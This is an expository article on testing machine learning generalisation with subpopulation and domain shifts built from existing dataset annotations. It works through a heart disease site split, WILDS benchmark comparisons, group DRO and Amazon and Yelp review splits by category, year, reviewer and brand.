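# Testing generalisation with subpopulation shifts built from existing dataset annotations

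## How an annotation becomes a test of generalisation

A machine learning model learns a task from examples, and researchers usually test it on other examples from the same collection. This shows whether the model can handle new cases of a familiar kind, but it shows much less about how the model performs when the kind of case changes, for example because a hospital in another country adopts it or people who write differently start using it. Researchers call such a difference between training data and later data a distribution shift, and they want to know how much it harms performance before anyone relies on the model.

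Researchers can test generalisation with little extra effort by using information that a dataset already contains. Many datasets include annotations made for other purposes, such as who wrote a review, where a photographer stood, or which hospital examined a patient. A researcher can divide the data by one of these properties, which is called the *attribute* of the split. The attribute must differ from the *label*, which the model must predict. Examples that share a value of the attribute form a *domain*. The model trains on the *source* distribution and is tested on the *target* distribution.

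### One column in a heart disease dataset

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) is small enough to show the whole procedure. It holds patient records from four places: Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and the Veterans Affairs (VA) medical centre in Long Beach, California. Each record has 76 variables, of which published experiments use 14, including age, type of chest pain, resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate. The label is a diagnosis from 0 (no disease) to 4, which experimenters often reduce to absent or present. The repository keeps a separate file for each place, so every patient comes with a site annotation. At first, according to the repository, machine learning researchers used only the Cleveland file, so this annotation went unused.

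Two later papers, *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) and *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), split the data by site, with Cleveland and Hungary as the source and Switzerland and Long Beach as the target. *Target contrastive pessimistic risk for robust domain adaptation* (2017) lists the counts per site, which show what else changes with this split.

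| Site | Patients | Without disease | With disease | Share with disease | Missing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | 303 | 164 | 139 | 45.9% | 6 |
| Hungary | 294 | 188 | 106 | 36.1% | 782 |
| Switzerland | 123 | 8 | 115 | 93.5% | 273 |
| Long Beach | 200 | 51 | 149 | 74.5% | 698 |

In the source, 245 of 597 patients (41%) have heart disease, compared with 264 of 323 (82%) in the target. The target records are also less complete, with about 3.0 missing values per patient compared with 1.3 in the source. If a model trained on Cleveland and Hungary is less accurate in Switzerland, it is unclear whether the drop comes from differences in the patients, the record-keeping, or simply the proportion of people who are sick. Most of the vocabulary in this field exists to distinguish such explanations.

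### The mixture formula

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, describe all such splits with one pair of equations. They treat the data as a mixture of domains. Each domain *d* has its own fixed distribution P_d over inputs and labels, and source and target differ only in how much of each domain they contain:

P_train = Σ_d q_train(d) · P_d

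P_test = Σ_d q_test(d) · P_d

The weights q are shares that add up to one. In the heart disease split, q_train is 0.51 for Cleveland and 0.49 for Hungary, and q_test is 0.38 for Switzerland and 0.62 for Long Beach. All other weights are zero.

No site there has a positive weight in both training and testing, so this is *domain generalisation*, where the training and test domains are disjoint and the model is tested on attribute values absent from its training data. Researchers usually look at the average error on the test domains. In *subpopulation shift*, by contrast, every test domain also occurs in training and only the weights change. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) simulates a very simple version, with two groups that make up 95% and 5% of the training data and 80% and 20% of the test data. For this kind of shift, researchers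 usually focus on the domain where the model does worst, since a model can do badly on 5% of its training data and still have an excellent average.

The two cases can overlap. A test domain may occur so rarely in training that it is effectively new. Some splits deliberately combine both cases. For a dataset of satellite images, Koh and colleagues hold out the later years entirely but include the same world regions in training and test, with the goal of good accuracy in every region.

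Authors also disagree on the names. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reserves "subpopulation shift" for changed proportions. *ProME* (2026), a paper on learning without group annotations, also describes a change in proportions, where the distribution inside each group can stay fixed. But Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, use the term for subpopulations absent from training, such as when a model trained on poodles and terriers has to recognise Dalmatians as dogs. Under the definitions above, that is domain generalisation. Two papers on "subpopulation shift" may therefore address different problems, so it is worth checking the weights before comparing their results.

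### Three ways to build a shift

A researcher can use an attribute column in roughly three ways: hold out some of its values, change the proportions of the values, or correlate the attribute with the label. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) defines all three and illustrates them with pictures of coloured shapes. The model has to name the shape (ellipse, heart or square), and colour is the attribute.

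To hold out a value such as red, the researcher removes every red shape from the training set but keeps red shapes in the test set, so that p_train(a = red) = 0 and p_test(a = red) > 0. Wiles and colleagues call this unseen data shift. They also require at least two other colours to remain in training, because a model that saw only one colour could not learn that colour can vary while shape stays the same. The heart disease split has two source sites, the minimum that meets this condition.

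Changing the proportions is a milder shift. A few red shapes stay in the training set, while all colours are equally common in the test set, so p_train(a = red) is far below p_test(a = red). This is called low-data drift in the same paper. Holding out a value is the extreme case, where the training set has no examples of it.

Tying the attribute to the label produces a *spurious correlation*, an association that holds in the source but not in the target. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), which adopts the three constructions, gives an example in which every training square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue. A model that uses only colour classifies every source image correctly, but it is right only a third of the time in a target where every combination of colour and shape is equally common.

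A short identity shows how the constructions fit together. With y for the label and a for the attribute,

p(y) = Σ_a p(y | a) · p(a).

Holding out attribute values or altering their proportions changes p(a), while tying the attribute to the label changes p(y | a). Wiles and colleagues point out that any shift in the attribute and label is some combination of these two changes, so they regard the constructions as building blocks.

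They also have to assume that inputs with given attributes have the same distribution in source and target, so that p(x | attributes) does not change. A version of this holds by construction when a researcher draws both sets from one pool and chooses examples only by label and by the attribute, since the red hearts in the training and test sets then come from the same pool. The assumption is much less likely to hold when the target is a separate collection with its own camera or staff.

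### Four basic types

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, a comparison of 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets, sort shifts somewhat differently. They start from *groups*, where a group is typically a combination of label and attribute value, such as "has heart disease, Hungary". They then assume that an input x consists of core features, which carry the label, and attributes, which do not. Bayes' theorem splits the classifier's task into three factors:

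P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] · P(y)

The leftmost factor links the core features to the label and should be the same everywhere. The middle factor depends on the attribute, and the last one on how common each label is. If the training data are skewed in either of these, a model that fits the data well picks up the skew. From this Yang and colleagues obtain four basic types of shift:

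| Basic type | In training | In testing | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute generalisation | some attribute values never occur | all values occur | hold out a value |
| Attribute imbalance | some values are much rarer than others | values are equally common | change the proportions of values |
| Class imbalance | some labels are much rarer than others | labels are equally common | change the proportions of labels |
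| Spurious correlation | the attribute goes with the label | the attribute is independent of the label, given the core features | tie the attribute to the label |

Class imbalance is the only new one of the four. It amounts to the second construction with the label in place of the attribute. The paper counts all four as subpopulation shift, so it uses the term in the wide sense.

Real datasets rarely show only one type of shift. CXRMultisite, a set of chest X-rays, has three of the four according to Yang and colleagues, and its largest group makes up 88.5% of the training images while its smallest makes up 0.2%. They measure spurious correlation by the normalised mutual information between attribute and label, 2I(A;Y) / (H(A) + H(Y)), which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. They measure both kinds of imbalance by normalised entropy, which for labels is H(Y)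 / log(number of labels). It is 1 for a perfectly even distribution and approaches 0 as one value becomes dominant. For attribute generalisation, they only check whether the test set has a subpopulation that the training set lacks.

The entropy measure for the counts in the heart disease table is 0.995 for Cleveland, where the diagnoses are nearly balanced, and 0.35 for Switzerland. A researcher who holds out Switzerland to test generalisation to a new site therefore also changes the class balance drastically.

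### Covariate shift and conditional shift

Shifts can also be classified without reference to the attribute. In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between source and target, while the relation between inputs and labels, P(y | x), stays the same. In *conditional shift*, P(y | x) changes, so two people with identical records can have different chances of the outcome depending on where they live.

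The jump from 41% to 82% sick patients is not enough to tell which of these shifts the heart disease split contains. If the doctors in Switzerland and Long Beach saw patients with worse test results, the disease rate could double with no change in what a given result means. Finding conditional shift requires comparing patients with the same test results at different sites.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, turn this comparison into a method. In their running example a model predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It trains on West Virginia, where its accuracy is 70%, and drops to 61% in Maryland. Write P for West Virginia and Q for Maryland, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average loss in each state on people with features x. The two can only be compared for kinds of people who live in both states, so the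 method needs a shared distribution S that concentrates on such people. Cai and colleagues take one with density proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), which is large only where both states have many people with features x. The rise in loss then breaks into three parts:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The middle part is the conditional shift, which holds the people fixed and changes only the state. If it is large, more data on similar people from West Virginia will not help, and the remedy is to collect labels in Maryland or look for a missing variable that explains the difference. The two outer parts are both covariate shift. The left part grows when Maryland has more of the people on whom the model already did badly in West Virginia, and reweighting the existing training data may be enough to deal with it. The right part grows when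 Maryland has people who were rare or absent in West Virginia and on whom the model does badly, and the remedy is to collect data about those people.

In practice nobody knows the densities p and q, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to guess which state a record comes from, and give most weight to the records it cannot place with confidence. The method needs some labelled examples from the target, but far fewer than training a new model there would take. It is useful alongside an attribute split, which defines the boundary between source and target (here a state line) but doesn't show what changes when a model trained on one side is used on the other.

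### Average loss and worst-group loss

How much a shift hurts performance also depends on the training objective. Standard training uses *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which chooses the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the training examples. A group with 1% of the examples therefore has about 1% of the influence.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) replaces the average by a maximum. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the two objectives as

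ERM: minimise over θ the mean loss on all training examples

Group DRO: minimise over θ the largest of the group means, max_g (mean loss on group g)

The mixture formula justifies using the maximum. Suppose that the test data may be any mixture of the training groups and that nobody knows which. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the loss on the worst group. Limiting that group's loss therefore limits the loss for every possible set of weights. The argument covers only changes in the proportions of the training groups, so it gives no guarantee about a domain absent from training, such as Switzerland in the split above. Group DRO also requires group labels for every training example, though not for the test examples.

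The matching score is *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa and colleagues give an example from MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers who wrote contradictions tended to use words like "no" and "never", so these words became a spurious cue. Of 206,175 training pairs, only 1,521 combine a negation word with the label "follows". A model trained with ERM got 82.5% of the test pairs right on average and 65.7% in its worst group.

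Group DRO on its own barely helped, reaching 66.4% accuracy in the worst group. A large neural network can fit nearly every training example, so the training loss is close to zero in every group and there is no worst group left to improve. The failure only appears on new data. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, before the network could fit everything, group DRO reached 77.7% in the worst group and 81.4% on average, while ERM with the same early stop stayed at 66.0% in the worst group. Strong penalties on large parameter values had a similar effect on their two image datasets, though not on MultiNLI. People therefore now combine group DRO's maximum objective with some restraint on fitting.

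A weakness of worst-group accuracy is that the worst group is often tiny. Crossing site with diagnosis divides the heart disease data into eight groups, the smallest of which contains only the eight Swiss patients without heart disease. A model that misclassifies one more of them loses 12.5 points of accuracy in that group. When groups are this small, how methods rank on worst-group accuracy can come down to luck.

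### What to subtract from what

Koh and colleagues explain that the source score minus the target score is a misleading measure of the damage done by a shift. Two things change between the scores: the relation between training and test data, and the test data themselves, which may be harder on the target. Their example is a model that finds the heads of wheat plants in photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Where farmers grow wheat more densely, the heads overlap and are harder to pick out, so even a model trained on those fields would do worse there. That part of the gap comes from the *intrinsic difficulty* of the domain, not from the shift.

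Suppose a model trained on domain A scores 88% on fresh examples from A and 80% on examples from B, a raw gap of 8 points. Suppose also that a second model, trained on B with the same amount of data, scores 82% on B. Then only 2 of the 8 points (82 minus 80) are due to the shift, since training on B would have recovered only those 2. The other 6 (88 minus 82) are there because B is harder. The raw gap can also understate the effect of the shift. If the second model had scored 90% on B, the shift would account for a loss of 10 points, but the raw gap would still be 8 because B would be easier than A.

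*Target contrastive pessimistic risk for robust domain adaptation* reports squared errors for a simple linear classifier on the heart disease data, with the diagnosis coded as −1 or +1. A classifier trained on Cleveland has nearly the same error on Switzerland (1.449) as on Long Beach (1.441). But a classifier fitted to Switzerland has an error of 0.213 there, and one fitted to Long Beach has an error of 0.613 there. Relative to these references, training on Cleveland instead raises the error by 1.24 on Switzerland and 0.83 on Long Beach. The reference errors are too low, because each classifier was scored on the same patients it was fitted to. Switzerland is also easy to predict because 93.5% of the patients there are ill, so a constant guess at the Swiss average already achieves an error of 0.243.

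Koh and colleagues distinguish five ways to obtain the *in-distribution comparison*, which is the reference score that one subtracts from. For each way, the table gives one of their datasets and the scores of ERM models on it. The gaps are not comparable across rows because the metrics differ.

| Comparison | Reference model trains on | Reference score comes from | Example | Reference | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
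| Test-to-test | target | target | none of the ten datasets | – | – |
| Mixed-to-test | source and target | target | wheat heads, new continent | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Train-to-train | source | source | animal photographs, new camera traps | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Average | source | all groups together | toxic comments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Random split | everything, shuffled | everything, shuffled | molecules, new structural types | 34.4 | 27.2 |

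The invented example uses a *test-to-test* comparison, which isolates the effect of the shift by keeping the test data fixed and changing only the training data. It requires a second training set from the target, as large as the one from the source. If B supplied only a tenth as many examples as A, the 82% and the 2 points would both be too low. In a typical split most of the data lie in the source, and none of the ten datasets had enough target data for a fair comparison. Switzerland, with its eight healthy patients, would not have enough either.

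*Mixed-to-test* is the practical substitute. The researcher replaces some source examples in the training set with target examples, keeping the size about the same, and scores both models on the target. This still controls for intrinsic difficulty, but it probably understates the reference score because the model has to fit both source and target rather than the target alone. It also serves as a sanity check, since the split may require something impossible if no model of the given kind can do well on both together.

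*Train-to-train* is another name for the raw gap. It needs no extra data or second model, but it does not control for intrinsic difficulty. That is acceptable if there is reason to believe that source and target are equally hard. The photographs in the table come from 323 camera traps that were divided at random, so neither side should be systematically harder. Santurkar and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they randomly assign subclasses, such as breeds of dog, to source and target. The reasoning does not apply to a few domains chosen by hand, as in the heart disease split.

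The *average* comparison, used for subpopulation shift, measures the gap between the worst group's score and the score over all groups. It needs only one model and one test set, which is useful when the groups are too small to train on separately. But a minority group can also be intrinsically harder, and this may explain part of the 36-point gap for toxic comments.

For a *random split*, the researcher shuffles source and target together and splits them again, keeping the training set the same size. The result is the score that a standard test would have given on the same pool of data. This method is simple, but it also fails to control for the test data, because the shuffled test set contains source examples that the real target lacks.

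Newer work mostly uses similar comparisons. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) takes intensive-care records from many American hospitals, trains on a hospital whose patients are close to the overall average in age, race and ethnicity, and tests on three hospitals that differ from it. The average hospital is also the benchmark without covariate shift. This benchmark is close to train-to-train and has the same blind spot. *ControlledShifts* (2026), on predicting the paths of moving objects, compares each model with a counterpart trained without a controlled shift.

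Training on a different domain does not always reduce performance. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) reports results for models trained at one hospital and tested on patients from another. Their performance was more often significantly worse than with in-distribution training, but it was sometimes slightly better. The pattern across hospital pairs was similar for different kinds of model (a correlation of 0.76 between logistic regression and a method based on decision trees), so it seems to depend more on which two hospitals are paired than on the algorithm.

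## Amazon reviews split by reviewer, product category, year and brand

Product reviews are far more numerous than the heart disease records, which covered fewer than a thousand patients, and they have several useful attributes instead of just the site. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), for example, draws on a collection of 233.1 million Amazon reviews. Each review has a text and a rating from one to five stars. Amazon also records who wrote the review, when, and about which product. It needs these fields to run its website, but each can also be used to split the data.

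The task is to predict the number of stars from the text alone. Reviewers supply the labels with their reviews, so no extra annotation is needed. The labels are somewhat arbitrary, however. Two customers may both write "works well, arrived on time" but give four and five stars, and a model that sees only the text must get at least one of them wrong. Accuracy counts only exact matches, so predicting four stars for a five-star review is as wrong as predicting one. Some researchers instead treat one and two stars as negative and four and five as positive, which makes the task much easier, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

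### Product category

Category is the oldest of these splits. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira introduced it in 2007 with reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. *Adaptive Semi-supervised Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Classification* (2018) describes the usual procedure: each category has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and a model trains on 1,600 reviews from one category and is tested on 400 from another. There are twelve such pairs. *Unsupervised and Interpretable Domain Adaptation to Rapidly Filter Tweets for Emergency Services* (2020) lists accuracies for all of them. These are the percentages for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier:

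| Trained on | Tested on books | Tested on DVDs | Tested on electronics | Tested on kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | – | 81.1 | 75.5 | 76.4 |
| DVDs | 81.2 | – | 72.5 | 76.4 |
| Electronics | 74.9 | 75.8 | – | 81.9 |
| Kitchen | 76.1 | 73.3 | 80.4 | – |

Within a column, the test category stays the same and only the training category changes, so the comparison isn't affected by some categories being harder than others. A classifier for DVD reviews does best after training on books and scores 5 to 8 points lower after training on electronics or kitchen goods. Books and DVDs form one pair of similar categories, and electronics and kitchen goods form another. The average score is 81.1% within these pairs and 75.1% across them. A recurrent neural network in the same comparison averages 86.2% and 82.1%, so the difference is 4.1 points for this stronger model, down from 6.0. These averages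 are more reliable than single cells, because a score on 400 reviews has a standard error of about 2 points.

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) returned to category splits with newer models in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They sampled 50,000 reviews from each of five clothing and two entertainment categories on Amazon, and had the models predict the exact number of stars. They also divided Yelp restaurant reviews into American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese food, and had the models predict only whether a review was positive or negative. Some of the models were pretrained transformers, neural networks that learn from large amounts of general text before they see any reviews. These models' accuracy changed only slightly on new categories and cuisines.

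Hendrycks and his co-authors suspect that the diversity of the pretraining text helps but is only part of the explanation. The amount of text can't be the whole reason, since GloVe, an older method for representing words, used about 840 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while the transformer BERT used about 3 billion.

Stable accuracy on a new category is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the new category may be easier. Koh and colleagues trained BERT on a million reviews of books, films and television, home and kitchen products, and electronics. It scored 75.4% on other reviews from those four categories, and between 69.4% (luxury beauty) and 91.2% (gift cards) on 23 new categories. On clothing, shoes and jewellery it scored 75.2%, only 0.2 points below its score on the original categories. But a second model, trained on clothing reviews, scored 83.0% on clothing,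 so training on the other categories instead had lowered accuracy there by 7.8 points.

The loss was smaller for pet supplies. The model trained on the four categories scored 76.8% there, higher than on its own categories, while a model trained on pet supplies scored 78.8%. A 2-point loss is small given the noise in these scores. Koh and colleagues also report validation scores, which come from a separate random sample of each category and should differ from the test scores only by chance. The two scores were 72.6% and 75.2% for clothing, and 72.9% and 79.7% for patio, lawn and garden products. Testing both models on the same pet reviews removes some of this noise, but probably not enough to make a 2-point loss convincing. The 7.8-point loss for clothing is much harder to attribute to chance.

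In most other categories the loss was smaller or absent, but the shift may still do harm there. Each comparison model trained on up to a million reviews from its own category. Some categories had far fewer, so their reference scores are probably too low, which would make the loss look smaller than it is.

More variety in the training data helped somewhat. Koh and colleagues also trained a model on the same number of reviews, all of them of books. The model trained on four categories did better on 20 of the 23 new categories, and its average advantage across all 23 was 1.5 points. Its largest advantage was 4.2 points, for patio, lawn and garden products. The two models were practically level on the Kindle store, which sells electronic books (73.1% and 73.2%), as one might expect when the narrower model was trained only on book reviews.

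The five-star splits also lack the balanced labels of the 2007 benchmark. That benchmark had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews in each category, so a change of category could not change the proportions of the labels, as it can in the five-star data. If nearly all buyers of gift cards give five stars, a model can reach 91% accuracy in that category while making little use of the review text.

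Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, used a much larger version with 43 categories and up to 100,000 reviews from each, again half positive and half negative. They also tried to measure three ways the text changes between categories. Vocabulary drift is the average of −log P_train(w) over the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs w in a review, so it is high when these words are rare in the training data. Structural drift applies the same idea to sequences of parts of speech, ignoring the words themselves. Semantic drift compares how a word is used in the training data and in the new text, since "sick" can mean ill or excellent. On the Amazon splits and a set of sentence pairs, these measures predicted accuracy on new domains with an error 16.8% lower on average than earlier measures. A shop entering a new category could use them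 to estimate a model's accuracy from the texts before it has labelled reviews to test on.

### Year

Year is perhaps the most realistic attribute to split by, since every deployed model is trained on past data and used on later data. Koh and colleagues trained BERT on a million Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 and tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2018. It scored 75.0% on the training years and 76.0% on the later ones. A second model, trained on reviews from 2014 to 2018, did slightly better than the first on those years, with the largest difference, 1.1 points, in 2018.

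The same experiment on Yelp showed a larger loss from training on older reviews. A model trained on a million reviews from 2006 to 2013 scored 76.0% on reviews from 2014 to 2019. A model trained on the later years did better, by at most 3.1 points (in 2018). As on Amazon, the first model scored higher on the later reviews than on reviews from its own training years (71.4%). Later reviews seem to be easier to rate on both sites, which could happen if, for example, more people give five stars.

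There are two reasons to be cautious about the apparently small effect of time. BERT dates from 2018, so it probably saw language from after 2013 during pretraining. The product mix may also differ between years. If a shop sells mostly books in one year and mostly phone cases in another, splitting by year also partly splits by category, and the category effects may add to the effect of time or offset it.

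Chang and colleagues removed this overlap in their own year split. For each year from 2001 to 2015, they sampled up to 5,000 reviews from every category, half positive and half negative, and kept the number from a given category the same every year. This left 33,000 training reviews per year. They tested each model only on later years. A loss of accuracy therefore cannot be due to changes in the product mix or the share of positive reviews. This makes the split less realistic, because a real shop's product mix does change, and a model in use has to cope with all the changes at once.

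### Reviewer

Koh and colleagues split the Amazon data by reviewer in their main benchmark. They included only splits with a large drop in performance, and splitting by category or year did not produce one consistently. Because the benchmark's shifts were selected for being harmful, it can't be used to estimate how often a change of domain lowers performance.

The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other people. Koh and colleagues first removed duplicates, very long texts, and products or reviewers with fewer than 30 reviews. They then randomly assigned reviewers who still had at least 150 reviews to the sets. The split therefore tests generalisation from some very active reviewers to other very active reviewers, and excludes people who review only occasionally.

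The model is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It gets 71.9% of the test reviews right. Since the aim is a model that works for everyone, Koh and colleagues also compute the accuracy for each reviewer and report the 10th percentile, which is 53.8%. Researchers who train models on many users' devices commonly use such percentiles, which are less erratic than worst-group accuracy would be with 1,334 groups. Accuracy for individual reviewers ranges from 12.0% to 100%.

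Only a little of this spread comes from testing on new reviewers. On held-out reviews by people from the training set, the model scored 74.7% on average and 57.3% at the 10th percentile, a gap of 17.4 points. For new reviewers, the average was 2.8 points lower and the 10th percentile 3.5 points lower. Reviewers were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups should be about equally hard and the raw differences are a fair measure of the effect of new reviewers.

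Part of the gap between average and 10th percentile is sampling noise. Each test reviewer contributes 75 reviews, and 75 reviews measure a person's accuracy only roughly. Suppose that the model had exactly the same chance, 71.9%, of getting any review by any person right. The standard deviation of the measured accuracies would then be

√(0.719 × 0.281 / 75) ≈ 0.052,

or 5.2 points. The 10th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, which gives 71.9 − 1.28 × 5.2 ≈ 65.2%. Koh and colleagues obtain 65.4% with the exact binomial distribution. A gap of 6.5 points would therefore appear even if no reviewer were harder than any other.

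Noise alone would produce a gap of 6.5 points, but it adds only a point or so to the observed gap of 18.1, because reviewers already differ so much. For independent sources of variation, it is the variances that add, so subtracting 6.5 from 18.1 would understate the real differences between reviewers. If the accuracies are roughly normal, a gap of 18.1 points implies a standard deviation of 18.1 / 1.28 ≈ 14.1. Removing the noise, which has a standard deviation of 5.2, leaves √(14.1² − 5.2²) ≈ 13.1. With an unlimited number of reviews per person, the 10th percentile would then be at about 71.9 − 1.28 × 13.1 ≈ 55%.

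The number of reviews per person matters more for Yelp, where Koh and colleagues built a similar split with 25 test reviews per person:

| | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers in the test set | 1,334 | 1,600 |
| Test reviews per reviewer | 75 | 25 |
| Average accuracy | 71.9% | 71.5% |
| 10th percentile, observed | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| 10th percentile if all reviewers were equally hard | 65.4% | 60.1% |
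| 10th percentile without noise (rough estimate) | 55% | 61% |

The observed 10th percentiles are only 2 points apart. If we remove the noise with the same calculation as above, again assuming roughly normal accuracies, they are about 6 points apart. Yelp reviewers seem to differ from each other considerably less than Amazon reviewers, but the small number of reviews per person hides this. The Yelp model also did no worse on new reviewers, scoring 71.5% on them and 70.9% on people from the training set. One possible reason is that the Yelp training set has 11,856 reviewers, more than nine times as many as the Amazon one. The models also differed (BERT for Yelp, DistilBERT for Amazon), which makes the two datasets harder to compare.

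Accuracy at the 10th percentile also changes in steps. One more correct answer raises a person's accuracy by 1.33 points if they have 75 reviews and by 4 points if they have 25. The Yelp model scored 56.0% at the 10th percentile on all four validation and test sets, which is 14 correct answers out of 25. A one-point difference between two methods on the Amazon split amounts to less than one review for the person at the 10th percentile.

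It is unclear why the model does so much worse for some reviewers. Unequal numbers of one-star and five-star reviews are not the main reason. Koh and colleagues trained a model with weights that gave each star rating the same total influence, and its 10th percentile accuracy was 52.0%, slightly lower than without the weights. Some reviewers' ratings may be intrinsically hard to predict because their texts contain little information about them. Checking this would require a separate model for each such reviewer, and a few hundred reviews are too few to train a good one.

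*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful shifts that still uses this split, lists vocabulary, sentence length and the distribution of stars as differences between reviewers. The 12.0% accuracy on the worst reviewer suggests that rating habits matter too, since random guessing among five options would get 20%. A model can do worse than chance if a reviewer's ratings systematically differ from what other people mean by the same words, for example if someone praises everything but always gives four stars.

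### When the same words mean different ratings

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) study this possibility in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, treating each reviewer as a domain. Posterior drift is a conditional shift in which the best prediction for the same input differs between domains. If one person's "pretty good" means five stars and another's means three, a classifier given only the text cannot predict both ratings correctly, however much data it has, so it also needs some information about the writer.

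Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on what such information is worth. They compare the best possible classifier that sees only the text with the best possible one that also sees some context about the reviewer. The bound rests on two quantities. The margin γ is the least amount by which, given text and context, the most likely rating is more probable than the runner-up. The disagreement ε is the probability that two contexts, drawn at random for the same text, lead to different best predictions. Then

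error without context − error with context ≥ γε / 2.

When two contexts call for different predictions, a classifier that sees only the text gives the same answer for both, so it departs from the best answer for at least one of them. If a share ε of pairs disagree, the classifier therefore departs from the best answer in at least ε/2 of single cases, and each departure lowers its probability of being right by at least γ. If γ were 0.2 and ε were 0.3, using context would raise accuracy by at least 3 percentage points. If all contexts led to the same prediction, both ε and the bound would be zero.

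Zhu and colleagues gave a language model 20 other reviews by the same person along with each review to be rated in the Amazon reviewer split. They left out the star ratings of the other reviews, so the model had to infer the person's habits from writing style alone. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and 10th-percentile accuracy from 55.1% to 56.4%.

Both gains are small. The accuracy of the model without context had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over three runs, about as much as the gain in the average. The gain at the 10th percentile is one review in 75. More reassuringly, in another version of the experiment, with the language model fixed and only a small classifier trained on top of it, context raised average accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

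It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from posterior drift. Twenty more reviews show which products a person buys and which words they use, and this could help even if everyone rated by the same standard. The Amazon data can't show how much each contributes, because each text has one author and one rating, so nobody knows what rating another customer would have given with the same words. Zhu and colleagues also use a dataset in which four or five people label the sentiment of each sentence and disagree about 40% of the time. Adding a profile of the annotator (age, income, politics and so on) raised accuracy on that dataset from 49.1% to 90.5%. Compared with this, the Amazon result suggests either that reviewers differ much less in how they rate a given text or that unlabelled reviews reveal little about how they differ.

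Past ratings should reveal more. Recent work with large language models mostly uses LaMP (Language Model Personalization), a benchmark that includes them. *PRISP* (2026) describes LaMP's product rating task, in which the model predicts the stars for an Amazon review and can consult the same person's earlier reviews and their ratings. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) puts the average history at more than 180 reviews. LaMP has a split by user and a split by time. In the user split that *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) describes, models train on 100 people and are tested on 50 others. In the time split, they train on the early part of each person's history and predict the later part.

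LaMP scores are hard to compare with those above because researchers report the size of the error in stars, not the share of ratings predicted exactly. In *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), which compares a range of personalisation methods, the root mean squared error on product ratings runs from 0.43 to 0.87 stars. If a model predicts whole stars, every mistake adds at least 1 to the sum of squared errors, so an error of 0.43 means that at most 0.43² ≈ 18% of predictions are wrong. Accuracy would then be at least 82%, compared with about 72% on the reviewer split of Koh and colleagues. But the review samples and models also differ, so past ratings may not explain the whole gap. *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) provides a better test by varying only the context. For 200 LaMP users, it compares models given no context, a random context, and examples from the user's own history. The random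 context matters because any extra review, whoever wrote it, might improve a model's predictions by clarifying the task.

Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, tested how well LLMs predict a person's rating of a new item from that person's past reviews. The models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, received five earlier reviews and a description of the new item, but not the text of the target review. Including the text of the earlier reviews as well as their star ratings improved the ranking of predictions for all eight models on all three datasets. On Amazon books, however, the models had larger errors than a baseline that predicts the person's average past rating. Ryu and Yanaka point out that most ratings in this dataset are at or near the maximum, so a high guess is usually close. A reviewer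 split therefore changes people's usual ratings as well as their writing style, and a model that is given only one text at a time has no information about those usual ratings.

### Brand

A shop that takes on a new brand might want to know whether its model still rates reviews correctly. Splitting Amazon reviews by brand would test this, but there seem to be no published results for such a split. The example below illustrates how to build one and where it can go wrong.

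The version of the data that Koh and colleagues distribute has a product ID for each review but no brand column. Brand names are in a separate file of Amazon product metadata. The researcher joins the two files on the product ID to label each review with its product's brand, then assigns some brands to the source and the rest to the target.

Brand names need cleaning before the brands are split between the training and target data. Some products have no brand, and dropping them may remove many cheap goods and leave an unrepresentative sample. Other names are inconsistent. If sellers list one company's shavers as "Philips", "Norelco" and "Philips Norelco", a program treats these as three brands, and a brand meant to be new in the target data may already be in the training data under another name. Merging the variants by hand is feasible for a few hundred brands but not for a whole shop. It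 also requires deciding whether two brands with the same owner count as one.

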